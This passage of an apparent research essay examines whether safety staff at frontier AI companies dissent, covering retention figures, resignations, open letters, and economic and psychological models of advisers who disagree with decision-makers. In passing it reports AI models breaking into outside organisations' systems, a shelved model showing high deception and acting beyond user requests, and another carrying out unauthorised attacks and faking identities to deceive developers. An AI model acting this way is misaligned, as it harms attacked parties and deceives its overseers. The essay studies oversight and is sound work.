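| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

The ratios of hires to departures are a poor substitute for retention because they depend on how fast a company is growing. If two companies of 1,000 employees both lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,200 people and the other 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though they lost the same share of staff. The two sources also give Anthropic very different ratios for roughly the same period, probably because they count different jobs in different ways. Both put Anthropic first, but neither shows whether it still keeps 80% of its recruits.

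Moneycontrol Hindi's *टैलेंट के बावजूद नौकरी नहीं* (2026) reports that Amodei credits careful hiring for people staying, and that he said two employees who left came back within two weeks and apologised. Careful hiring may well help, but DeepMind kept almost as many recruits without a known equivalent of the culture interview. DeepMind's waiting periods may have discouraged some people from leaving, and Anthropic's rising share price probably did the same at Anthropic.

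High retention is a good sign for dissent if people stay because they can argue and sometimes win. Employees told SignalFire that Anthropic welcomed intellectual debate and gave researchers autonomy, which supports this explanation. But retention would also be high if the interviews had let in only people who agree with the leadership, or if objectors kept quiet while they waited for their shares.

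These explanations predict different things about who leaves. If Anthropic tolerates disagreement, staff who have formally objected to a release should stay about as long as colleagues in similar jobs who haven't. If it depends on uniformity, there should be few formal objections, and the staff who made them should leave sooner. If many employees resigned once they could freely sell their shares, that would suggest they had stayed for the money. Anthropic could check the first two predictions from its personnel files, though it would have to find a way to count objections made in meetings.

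## How often safety staff at AI companies have dissented

Outsiders can't see companies' personnel files, so they judge dissent from resignations, open letters and the occasional cancelled release. Many employees have warned publicly about AI, and a few gave up a lot of money to do it. But there seems to be no public case of a safety employee at a frontier company refusing to approve a model that executives wanted to release.

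The table places the best-known cases on the ladder of dissent.

| Case | Safety post? | Highest level of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | A small minority | Public threat to resign, directed at the board |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Taking a concern to the board |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Yes, in governance research | Resignation in protest |
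| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes | Resignation in protest |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Several | Speaking publicly |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | Resignation, only partly in protest |
| Google and OpenAI letter on military use, February 2026 | Unknown for most | Speaking publicly |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Some | Little or none |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | No | Resignation in protest |
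| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | Speaking publicly, but against no particular decision |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | Unclear, perhaps none |

### The revolt against OpenAI's board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive after senior staff complained to directors about his honesty and his handling of safety. Those who complained included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board and co-led the company's long-term safety team. Altman returned as chief executive five days later.

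About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned, and most of the directors left. The staff had openly defied the directors, who supervised the chief executive. They risked fairly little, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt.

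Some people have claimed that safety researchers signed less often than their colleagues. They may be right, but nobody seems to have published a count by team. About 9% of all staff didn't sign. If roughly 30 people worked on long-term safety and they signed at the same rate as everyone else, about three of them didn't sign. Even if the number was ten, the overall total wouldn't look unusual. A list of signatories wouldn't show who refused to sign either, since someone whose name is missing could have been on holiday.

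The episode supports the worry that staff chosen by a company will side with its leaders, though only for staff in general. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because the employees were choosing between Altman and a board that had barely explained its decision. An employee could have signed the letter and still objected to an unsafe model the following month.

### The departures of 2024

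Jan Leike, who led the long-term safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a public post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. When OpenAI set up the team, it publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

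Leike's resignation is the clearest case of a disappointed believer. He had taken the job based on a promise, and he argued internally before he left. But he went on to join Anthropic, so he had not turned against frontier development in general. Resigning was also easier because he could do similar work for similar pay at a more cautious competitor. An Anthropic researcher who loses faith in the company has no obvious equivalent to move to.

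Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI let him keep the shares after the public outcry over its exit agreements.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, said he shared a memo with board members in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that he received a formal warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believed him would have had good reason not to write to the board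 themselves.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left, leaving around 16 of roughly 30. He thought people had given up individually rather than in an organised protest. Kokotajlo was a critic who had himself left the company, and his estimate included people who left for any reason. At least three researchers who left that year (Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders) publicly gave safety reasons. If all three belonged to the 30, about one in ten resigned in open protest, while nearly half left. The share who left because they disagreed with the company is probably between those two figures.

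Even one in ten in a single year would be a lot for a group that OpenAI's own managers had hired. That rate counts against a strong form of the first hypothesis, that people chosen by the company almost never object. But this group dissented mostly by leaving, and there is no public evidence that any of them delayed a model.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, including four who still worked there.

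All four of those current employees signed anonymously, and the named OpenAI signatories had all left already. The only person to sign by name while working at a frontier company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. Even though the letter was about the right to speak, signatories with something to lose at the company they were criticising were therefore the least willing to give their names.

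### Two resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic has had fewer public resignations of this kind. Mrinank Sharma joined in August 2023, came to lead its safeguards research team and left on 9 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The news site VKTR reported that he wrote to colleagues that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization.

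It is unclear how far Sharma's resignation was a protest. Sharma, a senior safety employee, wrote of pressure inside the company to set aside what mattered most, but he also warned of biological weapons and other global crises. He planned to devote himself to poetry, according to Heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*. He apparently found that the company was not living up to its values, which fits the idea of a disappointed believer. But the published accounts of his letter don't identify a model he thought unsafe or a decision he had opposed, so readers can't check what disappointed him.

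Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a much clearer protest, but he did not hold a safety post. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he left the industry when he resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

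Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so leaving then must have cost him a great deal. He had presumably passed the company's culture interview earlier in the year, and he then did roughly what candidates have to imagine when they answer its question about worthless stock.

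He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. His case doesn't fit the second hypothesis very well, because he had no broken promise to point to. He had come to reject the argument for racing, and his departure left Anthropic with one fewer objector.

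### Hubinger and Marks agree and stay

Two safety leaders at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, The Next Web reported. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing what models are thinking, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

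Hubinger's and Marks's posts count as public speech about danger, but they barely count as dissent, because they opposed no decision by Anthropic. Neither researcher asked the company to cancel a model or stop training one, and Marks gave the usual reasons why companies continue, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who publicly admits that the company has no plan for its most serious problem is being unusually candid, and a head of drug safety who wrote that the firm's main product might kill everyone would probably soon lose the job. Anthropic's leaders, however, have given similar warnings for years.

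Safety staff at Anthropic seem to recognise danger very well, but it is much less clear from their posts whether they would act on it. Hubinger and Marks may think that staying and doing good research is the most useful response, and they may be right. But an employee who already puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and sees that risk as a reason to keep working, will need a more specific reason to refuse to approve a release.

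### Google and OpenAI staff on military use

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to support Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

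About 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company had signed by then, compared with at least 0.5% at OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees. Most of Google's staff do not work on AI, so its percentage is a poor estimate of the share of its AI staff who signed. The published counts don't separate safety staff from other employees.

The signatories at Google took a position that their company had moved away from a year earlier, when it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. OpenAI's signatories had an easier time, because Altman told staff that week that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But about half of all signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that many expected some risk to their careers.

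### "Pacing the Frontier"

A letter with far more signatories followed in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were mainly worried that AI would soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control.

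A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made a slightly later count and compared it with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatories had passed 1,300 by September.

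| Employer | Signatories in the saved list | Signatories in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | – |

The percentages are rough. Google's signatories include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer in its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9%. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, and many signatories gave no job title, so it can't be used to calculate what share of safety staff signed. Many of the best-known safety staff did sign, including Hubinger and Leike at Anthropic, Saachi Jain at OpenAI, Anca Dragan and Neel Nanda at Google, and Summer Yue at Meta. Coxon also signed, about six weeks before resigning.

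Junior engineers who signed this letter were agreeing with their bosses, so their signatures aren't evidence of dissent. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jared Kaplan, whose approval Anthropic needs before a release; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. If the letter had opposed the companies, it would be by far the best evidence that their staff dissent.

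The signatories also asked nothing of their own employers. They wanted the government to make a coordinated slowdown possible later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down or pause immediately. Rules that bind everybody would benefit a company that fears its rivals. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

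Signing a letter is good evidence that someone is a willing dissenter only if willing dissenters are much more likely to sign than other employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of employees are willing dissenters, and that 12% of them sign a letter the chief executive has signed, compared with 9% of the rest. The chance that a signatory is a willing dissenter is then 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.072), or 25%, hardly more than the 20% among all staff. For a letter condemning the company, the rates might be 5% and 0.2%. Far fewer people would sign, but the chance that a signatory is a willing dissenter would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0016), or 86%.

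The share of signatures that were anonymous roughly indicates how risky people thought it was to sign each letter. It was 24% for "Pacing the Frontier", compared with about half for the letter on military use and 6 out of 13 for "Right to Warn". Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only big company conspicuously absent. Its staff may not have shared the concern, or may have been less confident that their leaders would approve.

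Some signatories went further than the text they signed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another OpenAI employee signed but said they opposed stopping. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers chose the wording so that people with very different views could accept it. Nate Soares of MIRI, the nonprofit that wants to halt superhuman AI, complained that the wording played down the danger of extinction. Both are probably right, since fewer staff would have signed a blunter text, but outsiders would have learned more from it about what staff believed.

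The letter may still have changed what the companies did. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Some people in the industry credited the letter, although both companies had plenty of other reasons to pause, including that their models had just broken into other organizations' systems. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. If the letter contributed, staff influenced a major decision without having to oppose their employers.

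Staff can also have influence because the company fears losing them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. He wasn't an insider, and his claim is hard to test. If he is right, some of the most effective dissent comes from people who never resign, because their managers can guess that they might.

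### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the idea that company-appointed safety staff are too compliant. The company had planned to launch the model in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said publicly that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

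The decision was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to drop the model just before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the theory that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound excitingly powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model for future versions while it worked on the faults.

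Everyone known to have been involved worked for OpenAI, including the staff who ran the tests. OpenAI's managers had chosen Jain, who reported to an executive also responsible for research. Although this arrangement looks badly designed for stopping a product, it did stop one, which is evidence against the view that such staff will always find a way to say yes.

It is less clear whether anyone dissented. The executives may have wanted to go ahead until Jain argued them out of it, which would make this the most impressive case in the table, or they may have looked at the results and agreed with her at once. The public accounts don't show which happened. Immediate agreement would be just as good for users, but it would only show that safety staff can stop a release when the leadership is willing to listen. OpenAI had strong reasons to listen after a summer of break-ins by its own models.

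An earlier release makes the record less reassuring. The day OpenAI's decision became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. If any of OpenAI's safety staff objected to releasing it, they were overruled and the public never heard about it.

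Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but thinks a private company should not make such decisions alone. A competitor with the same test results could have released it, and OpenAI might decide differently next time. We can't tell from one good decision how often the same people would make one if the results were less clear or the company needed revenue more urgently.

### Why the record is hard to read

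Most dissent probably happens where outsiders can't see it. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Zico Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit, which is how the public learned that the company's safety committee had twice asked for delays.

Public attention is also a poor guide to how serious an objection is. Leike ran a safety team and described specific failures at his company, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's drew about a million in two days. Coxon was more junior and did not work on safety, but his post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). More senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, and Fortune's explanation is that the public had become more receptive to it. News coverage therefore exaggerates the rise in dissent in September 2026, since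 a large part of the change was in the public's response.

Resignations are visible, but they remove the dissenter. When Leike left, OpenAI lost someone who had been arguing with its leaders for months. A company with many public resignations may therefore have less internal dissent afterwards than one with none. The motives of people who leave are also often unclear. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in the summer of 2026, and although the timing was suggestive, it isn't enough to count them all as dissenters.

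Nobody knows how many unsafe decisions there were to object to. Anthropic has had fewer protest resignations than OpenAI, which could mean that it made better decisions, hired staff who minded unsafe decisions less, or gave them better ways to object internally.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of any published comparison of safety staff by how they were hired. The frontier companies also seem to have no group of safety employees appointed by outsiders. The record can therefore show that staff chosen by management sometimes dissent, but not whether people chosen by someone else would have dissented more often.

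Even if outsiders appointed some safety staff, public protests are so rare that it would take a long time to tell whether those staff protested more than management's appointees. Suppose that 1% of the staff chosen by management and 2% of those chosen by outsiders protest publicly each year. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 2,300 person-years of data for each group, or 23 years with 100 people in each. Written internal objections should be much more common. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other filed at least one a year, the same study would need about 290 person-years for each group, or roughly three years. The companies would have to record the objections consistently and let an outside researcher count them.

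## Whether a reviewer who disagrees with the company is more useful

An objection makes AI safer only if it changes what a company does. For more than forty years, economists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which one person has information, another makes the decision, and the two have different goals or beliefs. They mostly judge an adviser by how well the decision-maker does. That standard is incomplete for a safety reviewer, because the public also bears the risk and may want more caution than the executives do. Psychologists have instead tested whether groups think better when one member really disagrees.

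### Why advice gets vaguer when goals differ

The standard model of advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a fact and reports it to a receiver, who can't check the report but knows what the sender wants. The sender reveals only a range that contains the fact. The closer their goals, the more the receiver can learn. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof but confirmed the theorem about ranges.

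Suppose Lind, the head of testing at the invented company Halden, alone knows how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. Halden's executives want the strength of the safeguards to match that number, but Lind wants them 10 points stronger. Lind would add 10 to any exact figure the executives believed, so they don't believe exact figures. Lind can still credibly tell them whether the danger is above or below 30, and they respond with safeguards of 65 or 15, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, Lind wants safeguards of 40, which is 25 points from both, so Lind gains nothing by lying. The executives could learn which of five ranges the danger was in if Lind wanted only 2 points more than they did, but they would learn nothing if Lind wanted 25 points more.

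In the model, an accepter is more useful than an objector when a reviewer can give only a verdict. The invented accepter described earlier recognised 50% of unsafe decisions, and the objector 80%. Suppose they also wrongly call 5% and 40% of safe decisions unsafe, and that one decision in five is unsafe. When the accepter objects, the chance that the decision is unsafe is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. When the objector objects, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. An executive who knows this will reasonably take the accepter's objection more seriously. The objector's approval is slightly more reliable, since 8% of the decisions they approve are unsafe, compared with 12% for the accepter.

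### When to let the reviewer decide

Halden's executives could avoid vague advice by letting Lind choose the safeguards. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker should let a better-informed expert choose unless the difference between their goals is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the example, suppose the executives' loss is the square of the gap between the safeguards they want and the ones they get. If Lind decides, the safeguards are always 10 points too strong for them, a loss of 100. If they ask Lind and then decide for themselves, their average loss is about 308, because they know only the range. They should let Lind decide unless Lind wants safeguards more than about 29 points stronger than they do. If the public also wants safeguards 10 points stronger than the executives do, Lind's choice is exactly what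 the public wants.

Dessein also found that a decision-maker is usually worse off keeping a veto over the expert's choice, unless the conflict between them is extreme. With a veto in place, Lind would start choosing safeguards that were unlikely to be vetoed, and those choices would be less informative about the danger.

This argument assumes that the expert already has the information. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision studies whatever matters to them personally. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker may instead study questions that matter to both of them, because the decision-maker discounts advice based on the expert's private concerns. In those cases, asking the expert for advice works better than letting the expert decide.

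### Executives may tell a distrusted reviewer less

Reviewers also depend on information from executives. If the executives are the senders in Crawford and Sobel's model and the reviewer can hold up a release, the executives have a reason to be vague with a reviewer who wants to stop. They might tell Lind that a new training method is "similar to the last one" and leave out the odd behaviour that appeared halfway through, though they might mention it informally to an accepter they trust.

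This is an inference from the model, and there is no direct evidence of how often it happens at AI companies. But it is a serious problem for outside appointment, because reviewers, like the directors on OpenAI's safety committee, can't ask for a test log they don't know exists. A reviewer whom executives distrust would need direct access to the models, test logs and incident reports.

### Why staff report what the boss already thinks

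Agreement can also make advice worse. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast studied firms that reward staff according to a manager's opinion of their work. The manager can't see how carefully someone investigated, so a report that matches the manager's impression looks like good work. Staff have a reason to guess that impression and move their reports towards it.

Lind might find a 30% chance that a safeguard will fail when the chief scientist expects 10%. Reporting 30% could look like careless testing, so reporting 15% would be safer for Lind's bonus. The chief scientist would then take the 15% as support for an estimate that Lind had partly copied. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop performance pay and accept less effort from its staff in exchange for honesty.

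*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, by Ewerhart and Schmitz, shows that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, contrary to the view that firms must choose between them. Such a contract would be harder to write for catastrophic risks, because nobody may ever learn which tester was right.

Replacing Lind with an objector would not solve this problem if the chief scientist still set the bonus. The objector might care enough about the danger to report 30% anyway, but would have the same financial reason to shade the figure. Changing who judges and pays the reviewer deals with the cause more directly. Some evidence from ordinary companies suggests that it helps to have senior staff who don't owe their jobs to the current boss. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) found that firms tended to be less profitable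 when fewer of their top executives had joined before the chief executive took over.

### Why a reviewer who disagrees may search harder

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) makes the best theoretical case for hiring someone who disagrees. In its model, an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing but start with different estimates of the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can hide evidence but can't fake it.

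Suppose the executives put a model's danger at 30 and Lind puts it at 50. Without new evidence, the executives will choose safeguards that Lind thinks are 20 points too weak. Lind expects a good test to give a result of about 50. If it does, and the executives give the test and their earlier view equal weight, they will move to 40, which Lind thinks is 10 points too low. A tester who agreed with the executives would not expect the test to move them in any particular direction.

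If everyone sees the test result, the adviser's gain from getting one is

gain = reduction in uncertainty + μ² − ((1 − ρ)μ)²,

where μ is the initial disagreement and ρ is the weight that the executives give to the evidence. With μ = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the part of the gain that comes from persuasion is 400 − 100 = 300. For a disagreement of 10 points, it is 75, and for a like-minded adviser it is zero. If reducing uncertainty is worth 200 to each of them, the three advisers gain 500, 275 and 200 from the same test. The adviser who disagrees most therefore works hardest to get a result.

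When only the adviser sees the result, Lind has another reason to find evidence. If Lind claims to have found nothing, the executives may suspect that Lind is hiding a reassuring result and choose weaker safeguards.

The suspicion is justified, because Lind would hide results that were only moderately reassuring. Lind would report alarming results, and also very reassuring ones, since those would change Lind's own mind. If advisers always worked equally hard, the executives would do best with someone who agreed with them and hid nothing. But Che and Kartik prove that when effort varies, some disagreement is better than none, because an adviser who disagrees slightly hides very little and works noticeably harder. They do not show that the adviser who disagrees most is the best one.

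A pessimistic reviewer who hides reassuring evidence may needlessly delay a useful model. A reviewer more optimistic than the executives would instead have an incentive to hide moderately alarming evidence, which could be much more dangerous for the public.

It also matters why the reviewer disagrees. Two people may agree about how dangerous a model is but disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who differs only in this way does not expect evidence to persuade the decision-maker. Such an adviser also hides evidence but has less reason to look for it, and a small difference of this kind need not help the decision-maker at all. The advisers who look hardest for evidence are "zealots", who want a particular decision and expect the evidence to support it, unlike "skeptics", who want the decision but doubt that the evidence will help.

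Why a reviewer objects may affect how hard they look for problems. Someone who opposes Halden's frontier development because they expect its models to deceive people has a strong reason to test for deception. Someone who opposes it because they think no private company should have so much power may expect the same test to find nothing, and put little effort into it. A reviewer who accepts the development but is much more frightened than the executives could work harder than this second objector.

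Both sides may welcome the same test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. The executives and Lind would therefore find it easiest to agree on a test, and on what would count as failing it, before either had seen the results.

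Che and Kartik also reach a different conclusion from Dessein about who should decide. In their model, the adviser must first look for evidence, and has less reason to look if he can impose a decision. They find that an executive does better by keeping the decision and hiring someone who disagrees slightly than by handing it to someone who agrees. This is sensible advice for an executive, but the public might prefer a less diligent reviewer who can stop a dangerous model to a diligent one whom the executives ignore.

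### Opposed advocates and independent approval

A company could also assign the case for release and the case against it to different people. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can produce more evidence than asking one neutral person to investigate both. The argument depends on paying investigators according to the final decision.

Halden might ask Lind to look for reasons to release a model early and reasons to delay it, with the planned date as the default. If Lind finds a good reason for delay and then an equally good one for early release, the two cancel out and the date stays the same. So a tester paid a bonus for changing the date would stop after finding the first reason. If two testers were each responsible for one side, both would have an incentive to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory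 to contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Each advocate may hide evidence that helps the other side, so the method needs two capable opponents and someone to judge between them. Frontier companies already have many people who want to release models, including product managers, sales staff and researchers who have spent months on them. An objector in the safety team could argue the other side, but would be poorly matched against a product team of 200 if given only two assistants and an old copy of the model.

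A reviewer who can refuse proposals can also change what other people propose. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, models a trader who chooses between a riskier and a safer asset, and a risk manager who can refuse the purchase. Public information indicates which asset is likely to pay off. The trader earns a bonus if the chosen asset does well and loses nothing if it fails, so the riskier one is always tempting.

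In a simple version, the risk manager earns the same from either asset if it succeeds, and the chance of approval rises in proportion to the chance of success. If the information is right with probability θ, the trader will choose the asset it favours as long as

bonus from the riskier asset / bonus from the safer asset < (θ / (1 − θ))².

The fraction is squared because the favoured asset is more likely both to win approval and to pay off. If the information is right 70% of the time, the riskier asset's bonus can be up to 5.4 times the other asset's before the trader ignores the evidence. The limit falls to 2.25 if the information is right only 60% of the time. At 70%, the limit is 2.7 if the risk manager earns twice as much when the riskier asset succeeds.

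A safety officer's independence may therefore matter even if the officer never refuses anything, because a research team that expects a refusal may fix the AI model first. The public record of frontier companies contains no refusals, but that doesn't by itself show that reviewers are weak. The same reasoning does, however, give a reason to worry about reviewers with large shareholdings, who benefit when a risky release succeeds.

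Landier and colleagues also show how favours can defeat independent approval. A trader with a lot to gain has reason to offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a better job on the trading side. They point to Société Générale, the French bank that lost $7.7 billion in a fraud discovered in January 2008. An internal inquiry there found that an employee in a control department had colluded with the trader. An AI company's reviewer might hope for a research job under the person whose model they are reviewing. A reviewer who disagrees with the company would probably find that job less attractive, but might still want a promotion.

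### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If disagreement improves decisions, companies might prefer to ask a reviewer who agrees with them to argue the opposing case. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether this works as well as real dissent. She describes two of the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first study, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everybody initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three, but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant, and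 the third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that the person arguing for high compensation was sincere, while others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise had apparently made them more confident in a view it was meant to challenge.

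The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured solutions to a problem. Groups of four discussed a management issue for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting comments from a script. In one version, the accomplice appeared sincere. In three others, the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the participants either didn't know the accomplice's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of the script, or knew it matched the script.

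Only sincere dissent led participants to produce more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative. The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly. Even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the argument, the benefit disappeared if that person had been asked to make it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

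Giving an objector an official post as the company's dissenter might reduce their influence, because colleagues might hear every objection as part of the job. An objector who has ordinary testing duties, and who approves some models and objects to others, might have more influence.

The experiments don't settle what would happen at an AI company. The participants discussed a short case with strangers, and none had spent a year building what they were discussing. Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, which are only indirect evidence that a group would make a safer decision. A safety reviewer also has test results, and a dangerous result is equally dangerous whether the reviewer presenting it disagrees with the company or is only playing devil's advocate.

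Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different favourites did better, even when nobody had started with the right one. This supports hiring people with different views, but the groups could succeed only because each member had information that the others needed, and a reviewer who sees only the executives' summary has much less to contribute.

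Assigned dissent also has some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared using a devil's advocate with debating a plan and a counter-plan, in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. The study compared only these two methods, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's finding that a sincere dissenter works better than a devil's advocate.

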